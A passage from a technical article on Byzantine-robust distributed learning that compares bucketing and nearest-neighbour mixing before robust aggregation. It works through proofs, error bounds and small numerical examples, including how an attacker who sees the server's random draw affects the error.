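| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.20 V_S | 17 V_S |
| 4 | 1 | 17 | 4 | V_S | 8.3 V_S |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 0.46 V_S | 57 V_S |

With two Byzantine workers, buckets of two improve the bound a little, but the largest permitted buckets make it three times worse. With four Byzantine workers, the only permitted bucket size makes the bound almost seven times worse, raising it from 8.3 to 57. Averaging over the number of buckets that are actually contaminated lowers the 57 to about 38, which is still well above 8.3.

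These are upper bounds, and the true errors may be much smaller, but bucketing does reduce robustness here. Suppose four of nine buckets are contaminated and the Byzantine workers send very large positive values. The coordinate-wise median then returns the largest of the five clean averages in each coordinate. Without bucketing, the same attack makes it return the ninth smallest of 13 honest values, which is closer to the middle.

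The trimmed mean loses even more, because bucketing at the limit removes the averaging that gives it its small κ. With nine buckets and f = 4, it drops four values from each end and keeps one, so it becomes the median. The same happens with five buckets and f = 2. Allouah and colleagues point out that the trimmed mean and the median are identical after bucketing in their experiments.

### Theorem I

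Karimireddy and colleagues' main result on aggregation, Theorem I, combines Lemma 1 with three of the basic rules. Let δmax be a fraction of bad inputs that a rule can tolerate, and set s = ⌊δmax n/f⌋. With ρ² as in Lemma 1, the theorem gives:

| Rule after bucketing | Bound on E‖F(y₁, …, y_m) − x̄_S‖² | Tolerated fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | O((f/n) ρ²) | δmax < 1/4 |
| Geometric median | O((f/n) ρ²) | δmax < 1/2 |
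| Coordinate-wise median | O(d (f/n) ρ²) | δmax < 1/2 |

The notation O(·) hides constant factors, and d is the number of model parameters. All three combinations are therefore agnostic robust aggregators as defined earlier, although the median's constant c grows with d.

The expectation is taken jointly over the permutation and the minibatch noise, but not over the Byzantine workers' behavior, so the bound holds for any vectors they send.

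The factor f/n comes from the choice of s. A clean bucket has a spread of about ρ²/s, and s is close to δmax n/f, so the spread is about (f/n)ρ²/δmax. As Byzantine workers become rarer, the buckets grow and the error shrinks. However, the constants become very large when the aggregator has no spare tolerance for Byzantine inputs. For the geometric median with δmax = 1/2 − ν, the paper gives c = 1/(ν(1/2 − ν)), though the preceding line of the proof yields 1/(ν²(1/2 − ν)). Both expressions grow without limit as ν approaches zero and s approaches n/(2f).

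Karimireddy and colleagues recommend s = 2, which they found sufficient in their experiments. But a fixed bucket size doesn't give an error of order f/n. Suppose there are 1,000 honest workers and one Byzantine worker. A quarter of the honest workers send 1 and the rest send 0, so the honest average is 0.25. With s = 2, about 56% of random pairs consist of two zeros, so the median of the bucket averages is almost always 0, as it would be without bucketing. Its squared error is a third of the honest variance, and adding more honest workers in the same proportions doesn't reduce it. With s = 10, most bucket averages lie near 0.25 and the median is usually 0.2 or 0.3. The theorem would allow buckets of several hundred workers here.

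### Later improvements to the theorem

The factor d in the median's bound comes from one loose step in the proof. Karimireddy and colleagues bound the spread in each coordinate by the spread of the whole vector, then add up d such bounds, so they count that spread d times. Allouah and colleagues work coordinate by coordinate and count it only once. Their proof also applies to bucket averages, so the factor disappears.

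Their bound for Krum likewise raises the tolerated fraction of bad inputs from a quarter to a half, so it requires only that fewer than half of the bucket averages be contaminated. With 17 workers and f = 4, this allows s = 2 rather than only s = 1, although the constants may again cancel the benefit.

Some later papers still use the original figures, so their results for the coordinate-wise median and Krum are weaker than they need to be. *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient* (2023) lists c = O(d) for the coordinate-wise median and a limit of one quarter for Krum. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) reproduces Theorem I, including the factor d, as its Theorem 8.

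### Bucketing as a component in other proofs

Both papers use bucketing as a ready-made component. Their convergence proofs work with any agnostic robust aggregator, and bucketing turns Krum and the medians into such aggregators. Variational inequality problems include minimising a loss and finding an equilibrium between two competing models, so Theorem I has uses beyond ordinary training.

Variance-reduced methods combine well with bucketing. They reuse earlier gradient computations to shrink minibatch noise during training, while bucketing also reduces the spread caused by differences in workers' data. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022) introduces one such method, Byz-VR-MARINA, whose guarantee again requires a rule with bounded expected error. When all honest workers have the same gradients (G = 0), the method can reach any desired accuracy, as long as the Byzantine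 fraction is small enough for the rule to keep its guarantee. The result concerns the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen step, so the expectation can also cover the randomness of bucketing without changing the form of the result.

### The breakdown point

In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) express the limit on s as a loss in breakdown point, the smallest proportion of outliers that can make a rule fail. The highest possible value is 0.5, which both medians attain. Buckets of two reduce it to 0.25 in the worst case, when every outlier lands in a different bucket. By the same reasoning, buckets of s reduce it to 1/(2s). Wang and colleagues propose a rule that keeps the full 0.5 without pre-aggregation. They also object that pre-aggregation adds computation, but with Krum, bucketing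 reduces the total.

The gap between the worst case and a typical draw depends on the number of workers. With 17 workers, five of them Byzantine (29%), and s = 2, contaminated buckets form a majority in 47% of draws, so a long training run would include hundreds of such rounds. With very many workers, the outcome hardly varies between draws. If a fraction δ of the workers is Byzantine, almost exactly 1 − (1 − δ)² of the two-worker buckets are contaminated, which passes one half at δ ≈ 0.293. So when between 25% and 29% of workers are Byzantine, a server with enough workers would have a clean majority of buckets in nearly every round, even though no deterministic guarantee is possible in that range.

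## How does nearest-neighbour mixing work, and what does it guarantee?

NNM chooses each group of vectors by distance instead of at random, and it produces n averages, one around each received vector, where bucketing produces about n/s. The server can't trust the f averages built around Byzantine vectors, but they are still only f out of n, so the method works for every f < n/2. In each round, the server does the following:

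1. Compute the distance between every two received vectors.
2. For each i, find the n − f vectors nearest to xᵢ, counting xᵢ itself.
3. Average those vectors to get yᵢ.
4. Update the model with F(y₁, …, yₙ).

When the five workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −104, with f = 1, the four vectors nearest to any honest vector, counting itself, are the honest ones, so all four become their average, 1.0. The false vector becomes (−104 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/4 ≈ −25.3. Each of the four basic rules then returns 1.0.

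The method matters more when honest workers disagree. In the earlier example, ten honest workers split evenly between −1 and +1, and one Byzantine worker sends +1, which decides the median. With NNM, each vector at +1 has ten nearest neighbours, six at +1 and four at −1, so it becomes 0.2. Each vector at −1 has five neighbours at each value, so it becomes 0. Mixing therefore moves the median from 1 to 0.2, closer to the honest average of 0.

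Allouah and colleagues point to an earlier scheme for training without a server that also averaged nearest neighbours. In that scheme, each honest worker measures distances from its own vector. A server has no vector that is guaranteed to be honest, so in NNM it averages the nearest neighbours of each of the n vectors and relies on the aggregation rule to limit the effect of the f bad results.

NNM computes n(n − 1)/2 distances, each over d coordinates, which takes on the order of dn² operations. Krum also compares all pairs, so adding NNM to it about doubles the computation. The coordinate-wise median takes only order dn operations and the trimmed mean dn log n, so with those rules mixing takes most of the time. Allouah and colleagues stress that the number of operations grows only linearly in d, since d may be in the millions or more while n is often small.

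### The proof in three steps

Allouah and colleagues prove that if F is (f, κ)-robust, then NNM followed by F is (f, κ′)-robust with

κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) (κ + 1).

The first step concerns the neighbourhood of a single point μ. Let y be the average of the n − f received vectors nearest to μ, and let S be any set of n − f workers. There are only n vectors in all, so at most f members of the neighbourhood lie outside S, and they displace an equal number of members of S. The vectors common to both sets cancel in the difference of the two averages:

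y − x̄_S = (1/(n − f)) [Σ_intruders (xⱼ − μ) − Σ_displaced (xⱼ − μ)].

Subtracting μ from every term changes nothing, because the two sums have equally many terms. Together they have at most 2f, so the squared length of the bracket is at most 2f times the sum of the squared distances. Each of the two groups contributes at most Σ_S ‖xⱼ − μ‖² to that sum. For the displaced vectors this is obvious, since they belong to S. For the intruders it holds because no n − f vectors have a smaller total squared distance from μ than the n − f nearest. The result is

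‖y − x̄_S‖² ≤ (4f/(n − f)) × (1/(n − f)) Σ_S ‖xⱼ − μ‖².

This step limits the Byzantine workers' influence. A false vector can enter the average only if it is at least as close to μ as the vectors it displaces, so an extreme value such as −104 is excluded.

The second step applies this inequality with μ equal to each xᵢ in S and averages the results. The average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over all i and j in S is 2V_S, by the same identity that linked the two definitions of robustness earlier. So the mixed vectors have a mean squared distance from x̄_S of at most (8f/(n − f)) V_S. With ȳ_S for their own average, that distance splits into two parts:

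(1/(n − f)) Σ_S ‖yᵢ − ȳ_S‖² + ‖ȳ_S − x̄_S‖² ≤ (8f/(n − f)) V_S.

The first part is the variance of the mixed vectors. The second is the squared bias, which is included because mixing can shift the average as well as reduce the spread.

The third step brings in F. Its robustness bounds ‖F − ȳ_S‖² by κ times the variance after mixing, and the bias covers the rest of the way to x̄_S. For any two lengths a and b, (a + b)² ≤ (1 + 1/κ)a² + (1 + κ)b². With a = ‖F − ȳ_S‖ and b = ‖ȳ_S − x̄_S‖, this gives

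‖F − x̄_S‖² ≤ (κ + 1) × (variance + squared bias) ≤ (κ + 1) (8f/(n − f)) V_S.

### Why no probability appears

The server makes no random draw, and every inequality in the proof holds for every list of vectors and every set S. The averages are over workers, not random outcomes. The guarantee therefore holds even if the Byzantine workers know all the honest vectors and the entire procedure before deciding what to send. If two neighbours are equally far away, the server may choose either, because the proof only needs the chosen neighbours to be no farther away than the rest. As with any (f, κ)-robust rule, minibatch noise doesn't affect the inequality.

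Allouah and colleagues suggest using faster, approximate search to find the neighbours, but this would undermine the guarantee because the first step of the proof needs the true nearest ones. Many approximate search methods are also randomised, so they could reintroduce randomness into the aggregation.

### How much the bound improves on the base rule

The new coefficient is smaller than the old one only if 8f(κ + 1) < κ(n − f), which rearranges to

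f/n < κ/(8 + 9κ).

Wang and colleagues cite this condition from *Robust Machine Learning*, a 2024 textbook by Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot. The right-hand side is below 1/9 however large κ is. For the geometric median, whose κ depends on f, the condition fails once about 9.4% of the workers are Byzantine.

With 17 workers, the proven coefficients before and after mixing are:

| f | 8f/(n − f) | Geometric median | Krum | Trimmed mean |
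|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.6 → 2.8 | 6.4 → 3.7 | 0.43 → 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 5.3 → 6.7 | 6.9 → 8.5 | 1.1 → 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 8.3 → 23 | 8.7 → 24 | 3.9 → 12 |

Allouah and colleagues ran their experiments with 17 workers, two to eight of them Byzantine. Even the smallest Byzantine fraction, 2/17, is above 1/9, so their lemma doesn't predict an improvement in any setting they tested.

The lemma gives a much stronger guarantee when Byzantine workers are rare. With 10 of 1,000 workers Byzantine, it lowers the geometric median's coefficient from 4.1 to 0.41, and the coefficient keeps falling in proportion to f/n. NNM is optimal in the sense that κ′ has the same order as the lower bound f/(n − 2f), provided that f/n stays below some fixed fraction smaller than one half. The constant is large, though, and in this example the proven coefficient is about 40 times the lower bound of 0.010.

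The error after mixing can be much smaller than the upper bound. In the example with eleven workers, the lemma bounds the honest vectors' mean squared distance from the honest average at 0.8 after mixing, down from 1, but the actual value is 0.02. Wang and colleagues likewise found that several rules with NNM still trained accurate models with 9 of 20 workers Byzantine, far beyond the threshold. At very high heterogeneity, the same combinations failed with only 30% of workers Byzantine. They suggest this is because more of each honest vector's nearest neighbours are Byzantine when the honest vectors are further apart.

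Mixing can also increase the error. Suppose four of 17 workers are Byzantine. Nine of the honest workers send 0 and the other four send 1, so the honest average is 4/13, or about 0.31. The Byzantine workers all send −0.99, which is slightly closer to 0 than 1 is. The 13 nearest vectors to any 0 are therefore the nine 0s and the four Byzantine vectors, which average about −0.30. All four basic rules return 0 without mixing and about −0.30 with it, so mixing nearly quadruples the squared error.

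This input also shows that a sharper analysis of NNM could lower the constant 8 to 4 at best. The honest vectors' mean squared distance from their original average is 0.21 before mixing and 0.26 after. As the false value approaches −1, the ratio of the second distance to the first approaches 16/13, which is 4f/(n − f). This expression exceeds 1 when more than a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, so no analysis can then show that mixing always brings the honest vectors closer to their original average.

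### The trimmed mean

The lemma never improves the guarantee for the trimmed mean, whose κ is already of order f/n without mixing. When f/n is small, the proven coefficient is about 6f/n before mixing and 8f/n after it. Comparing the full formulas shows that the coefficient is larger after mixing for every f between 1 and n/2.

In one of Allouah and colleagues' experiments, mixing raised the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy over five attacks from 27% to 79%. They conjecture that an average-case analysis could explain the gain. (f, κ)-robustness describes only the worst input, on which mixing may achieve nothing or do harm. An average-case analysis would assume something about how honest gradients are distributed and describe what happens on typical inputs. This approach seems reasonable, given how far the eleven-worker example falls below the lemma's limit. However, it would lose part of the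 present guarantee's appeal, because a result about typical inputs doesn't cover every input.

### Choosing f

NNM requires a value for f, because f sets the neighbourhood size. If the server uses an estimate f̂, it averages n − f̂ vectors in each neighbourhood.

Underestimating f can leave an aggregation rule with no robustness guarantee. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that for every f̂, there is a rule that withstands f̂ Byzantine workers but has no finite κ against any larger number. The trimmed mean is an example. If it drops f̂ values from each end and f̂ + 1 workers send the same enormous number, one of these values remains in the average.

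The two medians don't use f̂, so they avoid this problem unless they are combined with NNM. If f̂ < f, there are fewer than n − f̂ honest vectors, so every neighbourhood includes at least one Byzantine vector. Suppose three honest workers send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, two Byzantine workers send −104, and the server assumes f̂ = 1. The plain median is 0.9. With mixing, each honest vector becomes (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 − 104)/4 ≈ −25.3, and the median is also about −25.3. The Byzantine workers can move it arbitrarily far by sending more extreme values.

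Overestimating f is safe, as explained earlier, but it has a cost that no choice of rule can avoid. The same paper proves that any rule able to withstand f̂ Byzantine workers has

κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂)

when only f are present. Suppose all 17 workers are honest, nine send 0 and eight send 1, but the server has prepared for f̂ = 8. The rule must return 0, because the nine 0s could be the entire honest set. The true average is 8/17, and the squared error is 8/9 of the variance although nobody has attacked. With four Byzantine workers, preparing for eight raises the lower bound from 0.44 to 1.6.

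Mixing achieves the right order here too. If F is (f, κ)-robust and the server mixes with f̂ ≥ f, the new coefficient is at most 12f̂(κ + 1)/(n − f). For Krum, the coefficient is at most 84f̂/(n − f − f̂), which is 84 times the lower bound. The paper recommends keeping f̂ as close to f as possible without going below it. Wang and colleagues instead set f̂ to the largest whole number below n/2. Their own rule lost little accuracy, but the trimmed mean and Krum did poorly under some attacks.

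### Tighter bounds from gossip

In gossip algorithms, workers have no server and repeatedly average their vectors with those of the workers they are connected to. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, show that NNM is one step of a robust gossip algorithm, which the server simulates as if all n workers were connected to one another. Each vector moves towards the others by a robust sum of differences:

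yᵢ = xᵢ − (1/(n − f)) × robust sum over j of (xᵢ − xⱼ).

If the robust sum keeps only the n − f shortest differences, yᵢ is the average of the n − f nearest vectors. Other robust sums give other kinds of mixing. Gaucher and colleagues call a step a robust mixing with factor δ if it turns any coefficient κ into one of at most δ(κ + 1). For NNM, δ is 8f/(n − f).

They obtain 4f/(n − f), half as much, from a different sum. Suppose the server shortens every difference longer than τ to length τ, instead of dropping it, where τ is the length of the 2f-th longest difference. The f Byzantine vectors can then add at most fτ to the sum. At least f of the 2f longest differences come from honest vectors, and each of these is at least τ long, so the total length cut from them plus fτ is at most their original total length. The error therefore involves at most 2f honest terms, and the proof no longer has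 to count intruders and displaced vectors separately.

In the example where NNM quadrupled the squared error, this kind of mixing turns all 17 vectors into 0, so the basic rules do exactly as well as they do without mixing. It also raises the threshold for improving the proven coefficient to f/n < κ/(4 + 5κ), which is always below 1/5 instead of 1/9. For the geometric median with 17 workers, the coefficient improves with up to three Byzantine workers instead of one. With four, it is 11.5, half of NNM's 23 but still above the 8.3 without mixing.

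Gaucher and colleagues get a better coefficient still by not mixing at all. Their version of the Huber estimator, a classical robust average, starts from a guess, shortens the differences between the guess and the received vectors in the same way, moves the guess by their sum divided by n − f, and repeats. After enough repetitions its coefficient is as close as desired to

κ = 2f/(n − 3f).

With 17 workers, this coefficient is 0.14 for f = 1 and 1.6 for f = 4, compared with 0.43 and 3.9 for the trimmed mean. When f/n is small, it is only about twice the lower bound. But the formula requires f < n/3, while NNM with any of the four basic rules has a finite coefficient for f up to n/2. The Huber rule is also deterministic, so for small f the strongest of these worst-case guarantees requires neither random buckets nor nearest neighbours.

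### Losses with rapidly changing gradients

The convergence proofs behind these guarantees usually assume that the loss is L-smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two models. Some losses violate this. For ‖θ‖⁴, for example, the gradient changes faster and faster as θ grows. (L₀, L₁)-smoothness is a weaker assumption, which lets the rate of change grow with the gradient itself:

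‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇Lᵢ(θ′)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁ M) ‖θ − θ′‖,

where M is the largest gradient norm on the line between θ and θ′.

Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) adapt robust training to such losses in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*. Their server uses only the direction of the aggregate and always takes a step of fixed length γ, so a sudden large gradient can't make the step longer. They prove that the smallest expected gradient norm over T rounds is at most 4κG plus terms that shrink like T^(−1/4), where the expectation is over the random minibatches.

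Their κ is not the usual one. The analysis works with distances instead of squared distances, so they require

‖F − x̄_S‖ ≤ κ × (1/(n − f)) Σ_S ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖.

Mixing has a weaker guarantee without the squares. Bolatov and colleagues prove that NNM then gives κ′ = (8κ + 4) C f/(n − f), where C is a new constant such that no honest vector lies farther from the honest mean than C times the average distance. Some such C always exists, but it can be as large as n − f, in which case C f/(n − f) equals f and mixing makes the bound worse.

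The extra assumption isn't just a weakness of the proof. Consider again the input behind the lower bound on κ, with n − f workers at 0 and f at 1. The rule must return 0. If the f workers at 1 are honest, the error is f/(n − f), while the average distance is 2f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing one by the other gives

κ ≥ (n − f)/(2(n − 2f)),

which is more than 1/2 however rare Byzantine workers are. So under the unsquared definition, no rule can have a κ of order f/n for all inputs. The geometric median's coefficient, 2(n − f)/(n − 2f), is exactly four times this lower bound without any mixing.

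NNM can still help if Byzantine workers are few and the honest vectors all lie at similar distances from their mean, so that C is close to 1. Bolatov and colleagues use 20 workers in their experiments, three of them Byzantine. With those numbers, the geometric median has a proven coefficient of 2.4 on its own, and of 4.1 after mixing even if C is as small as 1.

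## How do the two methods compare on the same inputs?

Both methods can reduce the squared error to order f/n times the honest variance, NNM in every round and bucketing on average over its random permutations. This difference matters more when the error from a single draw can be far from the average. With nine workers, there are few enough possible draws to count them all.

### Inputs that defeat a given permutation

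Allouah and colleagues make two observations about bucketing, each with a short proof. One is that for every permutation there are inputs whose variance bucketing does not reduce, even if no worker is Byzantine. This happens when all s workers in each bucket have the same vector. Each bucket's average is then that vector, so the bucket averages are the original values, each appearing once instead of s times, and their variance is unchanged.

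For example, suppose the server has six workers and uses buckets of two, and the permutation pairs workers 1 and 4, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. If each worker in the first pair sends 0, each in the second sends 3 and each in the third sends 6, the six values have a variance of 6, and so do the bucket averages 0, 3 and 6.

In the proof, the inputs are chosen after the permutation, but in training the workers send their vectors before the server draws one. Only one of the 15 ways to pair up these six workers leaves the variance at 6. If the server instead pairs one 0 with a 3, the other 0 with a 6, and the remaining 3 with the remaining 6, the averages are 1.5, 3 and 4.5, and the variance falls to 1.5.

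So the observation rules out a guarantee that bucketing reduces the variance in every draw, but there is no input on which bucketing usually fails. With no Byzantine workers and full buckets, the expected variance of the bucket averages is, by the earlier calculation, below 1/s of the original for any fixed list of vectors. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a draw leaves the variance unreduced is then less than 1/s.

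The true share is often much smaller, and it falls as the number of workers grows. If four of eight workers send +1 and the other four send −1, bucketing in pairs achieves nothing when every worker is paired with one that sent the same value. This happens in 9 of the 105 possible pairings. With eight workers sending each value, it happens in about one of every 184 draws.

*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) argues, in similar terms to Allouah and colleagues, that bucketing may fail to reduce heterogeneity in some iterations, which gives Byzantine workers a better chance to disrupt learning. This is correct, but attackers don't create these iterations by themselves, because these also depend on the honest vectors, which attackers don't control. They have to wait for a draw that groups similar honest workers together.

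### A larger share of bad inputs

Allouah and colleagues also observe that bucketing can raise the contamination, as described earlier. In the worst case, the f Byzantine vectors fall into f different buckets, so f of the n/s bucket averages are bad, a fraction of sf/n.

With a single Byzantine worker, this worst case occurs in every draw, since the false vector contaminates exactly one bucket. The draws differ only in which honest vectors share that bucket and how the others are grouped. Under NNM, the fraction stays at f/n.

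### Nine workers, one of them Byzantine

Suppose there are eight honest workers, four sending +1 and four sending −1, and a ninth worker that is Byzantine. The honest values have mean 0 and variance 1. The server aggregates all nine values by taking their median.

Without pre-aggregation, the Byzantine worker determines the median by sending +1 or any larger value. The fifth smallest of the nine values is then +1, so the median is off by 1.

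**NNM.** Each vector becomes the average of its eight nearest vectors, so it leaves out only the one farthest away. Let the false value be b, somewhere between 1 and 3:

1. A worker at +1 is at distance 2 from each −1 but less than 2 from b. It keeps b and leaves out one −1, so its average is (4 − 3 + b)/8 = (1 + b)/8.
2. The Byzantine vector also leaves out one −1 and gets the same average.
3. A worker at −1 is farther from b than from anything else. It leaves out b, and its average is 0.
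4. Five of the nine averages now equal (1 + b)/8, so that is the median.

The error approaches 0.5 as b approaches 3, and the squared error approaches 0.25. When b exceeds 3, the false value is also the farthest from the workers at +1. All eight honest vectors then become exactly 0, as does the median, so the false value has no effect. If b lies between −1 and 1, the error is at most 0.25. Negative values of b give the same errors with the sign reversed, so no false value can make the error exceed 0.5.

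With s = 3, bucketing produces three buckets, one of them contaminated. If the Byzantine worker sends a huge positive number, the contaminated bucket has the largest average, so the median is the larger of the two clean averages.

The honest workers fill eight places, with three in clean bucket A, three in clean bucket B, and two in the bucket with the Byzantine worker. The four values of +1 are equally likely to occupy any four of these places, which gives 70 arrangements.

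- Bucket A contains only +1s in 5 arrangements, one for each place the fourth +1 can take. The same is true of bucket B, and both can't happen at once, so a clean average equals 1 in 10 arrangements.
- In the other 60, the larger clean average is 1/3 or −1/3. It can't be −1, because that would take six workers at −1.

The median thus errs by the full 1 in 10 draws out of 70, or one in seven, and by 1/3 in the rest. The expected squared error is

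(10/70) × 1 + (60/70) × (1/9) = 5/21 ≈ 0.238.

This is also the expected squared distance of a single clean bucket from the honest average, which is (1/3) × (5/7). The two values are equal because the honest values are symmetric around 0, so the larger and smaller clean averages have the same expected square.

Most of the bad draws reduce the variance. Only 4 of the 70 arrangements put three +1s in one clean bucket and three −1s in the other, which leaves the clean averages as far apart as the original values. In another six, the averages are 1 and −1/3, whose mean squared distance from 0 is 0.56 instead of 1. The median is still 1, because the contaminated bucket shifts it to the larger of the two. Checking that a draw has reduced the variance therefore doesn't show that the aggregate is accurate.

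An attacker who sees the draw before sending can do better by choosing the sign. A clean bucket contains only −1s in 10 arrangements too, and a huge negative number makes the median return −1 in those. Four arrangements appear in both lists, so the error is 1 in 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 draws out of 70. The expected squared error rises to

(16/70) × 1 + (54/70) × (1/9) = 22/70 ≈ 0.314.

Seeing the draw doesn't increase the largest possible error, which is still 1, but makes it more frequent.

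### Similar averages, different tails

The two methods are vulnerable to different false values. The next table shows what happens if the Byzantine worker sends the same value against each, without seeing the draw:

| False value | NNM, squared error | Bucketing, expected squared error | Bucketing, draws with an error of about 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 | none |
| Just under 3 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 4 in 70 |
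| 5 or more | 0 | 0.24 | 10 in 70 |

Against bucketing, the attacker maximizes the expected squared error by sending any value of at least 5, which makes the contaminated average the highest in every draw that matters. Against NNM, the attacker's vector has to be just close enough to the honest workers at +1 for them to include it, and the attack loses its whole effect if the vector is even slightly too far away.

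In each method's worst row, the expected squared error is almost the same, at 0.25 for NNM and 0.24 for bucketing, but the errors are distributed very differently. NNM errs by 0.5 every time the attacker sends the most damaging value. Bucketing usually errs by 1/3, but in one draw in seven it does no better than the median alone.

Over 100 rounds with the same inputs and a new permutation in each, about 14 rounds should have the full error. The chance that none do is about one in five million. With NNM, no round has the full error, whatever the attacker sends.

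However, the attacker can push NNM's output in the same direction by nearly 0.5 in every round. Under bucketing, the median is 1 in 10 of the 70 arrangements, 1/3 in 51 and −1/3 in 9, so its average is 0.34. If errors in opposite directions cancel over many small steps, bucketing does better here than NNM. Average squared error does not capture this difference, because a steady push and an occasional large one can give the same value.

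Bad draws are also common here because nine workers is an unusually small number. With seven honest workers on each side, one Byzantine worker and the same bucket size, there are five buckets. A huge false value then makes the median err by 1 only if two clean buckets contain only +1s, which happens in about one in 72 draws. NNM's largest error on these inputs also falls, from 0.5 to 0.29.

Without pre-aggregation, the trimmed mean does better than both combinations. It drops the highest and lowest of the original nine values and averages the other seven, so its error is at most 1/7 and its squared error at most about 0.02. With bucketing, the trimmed mean equals the median, so it also errs by 1 in one draw out of seven. Mixing doubles its largest error to 2/7.

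### How bad a single draw can get

In a bad draw, bucketing loses its improvement over the plain rule but keeps some of its robustness. As long as the contaminated buckets remain a minority by a fixed margin, the squared error stays below a constant times the variance of the honest inputs in every draw.

This follows from an argument similar to the one for NNM's guarantee. Suppose s divides n, so there are m = n/s full buckets, and suppose F is (f, κ)-robust on m input vectors. At least m − f buckets are clean, so let C be a set of m − f clean buckets.

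1. Within a clean bucket, Jensen's inequality says that the squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths. The bucket average yⱼ therefore satisfies ‖yⱼ − x̄_S‖² ≤ (1/s) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖², where the sum runs over the workers in that bucket.
2. Each honest worker is in only one bucket. Adding up the inequalities over C thus gives at most (1/s) times the sum over all honest workers, which is (n − f)V_S/s.
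3. Dividing by the m − f buckets in C bounds their mean squared distance from x̄_S by (n − f)V_S/(s(m − f)). Since sm = n, this equals V_S (n − f)/(n − sf).
4. That distance again splits into a variance and a squared bias. The last step of the NNM proof then applies unchanged and gives

‖F(y₁, …, y_m) − x̄_S‖² ≤ (κ + 1) × ((n − f)/(n − sf)) × V_S.

These steps don't depend on the permutation, so the bound holds for every draw, including those an attacker has seen in advance. If at most a fraction 1/2 − ν of the buckets can be contaminated, for some fixed ν > 0, then sf is at most (1/2 − ν)n and the middle factor is below 2. The geometric median's κ is then at most 1/ν², so its squared error is at most 2(1/ν² + 1)V_S. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof for the geometric median contains an inequality that holds for every draw, just before they take expectations. Combining it with the first three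 steps gives a slightly smaller constant.

The middle factor is at least 1 even when very few workers are Byzantine, because the bound must hold for every draw of the permutation. A draw may group identical vectors together, which makes Jensen's inequality an equality. For NNM, the corresponding factor is 8f/(n − f), which goes to zero as f/n does.

With 1,000 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the geometric median and buckets of 25, the proven coefficients are:

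| Method | Coefficient of V_S | Holds |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median alone | 4.1 | in every round |
| NNM, then geometric median | 0.41 | in every round |
| Bucketing, then geometric median | 0.39 | on average over the draws |
| Bucketing, then geometric median | 13.2 | in every draw |

The bound for bucketing on average is again nearly equal to the bound for NNM. The every-draw bound for bucketing is more than 30 times larger and is also worse than the bound without pre-aggregation. Loose constants explain only part of this gap. Suppose 275 honest workers send one value, the other 715 send another, and a draw fills 11 buckets entirely with the 275. If ten more buckets are contaminated and fall on the same side of the median, the aggregate equals the minority's value, and its squared error is 2.6 times the honest variance. Without bucketing, the median's squared error can't be much larger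 than the variance. However, a random permutation will practically never put 275 particular workers together in 11 of 40 buckets.

In the nine-worker setting, the largest possible ratio is 5/3. Suppose three honest workers send 5, the other five honest workers send −3, and the Byzantine worker sends a huge number. If the three 5s share a bucket, which happens in one draw out of 28, the median of the bucket averages is 5. Its squared error is 25 and the honest variance is 15, which gives the ratio of 5/3. Without bucketing, the median is −3, with a squared error of 9.

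*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) gives a different bound that holds for every permutation. After bucketing, Krum and the geometric median never return a vector longer than the longest one received. This is because a bucket's average can't be longer than its longest member, Krum returns one of these averages, and the geometric median can't be longer than the longest average. For the coordinate-wise median, the paper's bound is √d times as large.

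The longest vector may come from a Byzantine worker, so this bound alone allows an error of a million if the false value is a million. It becomes useful when the server first clips the vectors, shortening any that exceed a set length, as the paper's method does with gradient differences. The bound from Jensen's inequality needs no clipping, because the false values don't appear in it. But it requires a majority of the buckets to be clean, whereas the bound on length holds even if every bucket is contaminated.

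If a second of the nine workers were Byzantine and the server kept s = 3, that majority would be lost in three draws out of four, because the two false vectors would fall into different buckets. The attackers would then control two of the three averages and could move the median anywhere. The server would have to reduce s to 2 to prevent this. NNM with f set to 2 still has a finite coefficient, though the proven value of 20 is weak.

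*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* says that NNM requires too much computation to be used in large-scale distributed learning. The server computes 36 distances per round for nine workers, but 499,500 for 1,000 workers. For a few dozen workers, NNM adds only a modest amount of computation, and bad draws are also most frequent when there are so few workers.

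## Does randomness help against an attacker who knows the defence?

In the nine-worker example, bucketing's expected squared error rose from 0.24 to 0.31 when the attacker saw the permutation before sending. The value of a random draw thus depends partly on what the Byzantine workers know when they choose their messages. There are three levels of knowledge:

- The attacker knows the rule. It knows, for instance, that the server takes a median, but not that the server first averages random groups.
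- The attacker knows the distribution. It also knows the bucket size and that every permutation is equally likely.
- The attacker sees the draw. It knows which permutation the server will use before it has to send anything.

Let e(b, π) be the squared error when the Byzantine workers send b and the server draws π. An attacker who knows the distribution of π can cause an expected error of max_b E_π[e(b, π)]. An attacker who knows only the rule may match this by luck but can't exceed it. An attacker who sees the draw before choosing b can cause an expected error of E_π[max_b e(b, π)], which is at least as large because the attacker can ignore the draw.

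The error can be much larger if the attacker sees the server's random draw before acting. Suppose the server draws a number uniformly from 1 to 100 and makes a squared error of 100 if the Byzantine worker sends that number, and no error otherwise. If the worker can't see the number, the expected error is at most 1 whatever it sends. If the worker sees the number first, it can make the error 100 in every round.

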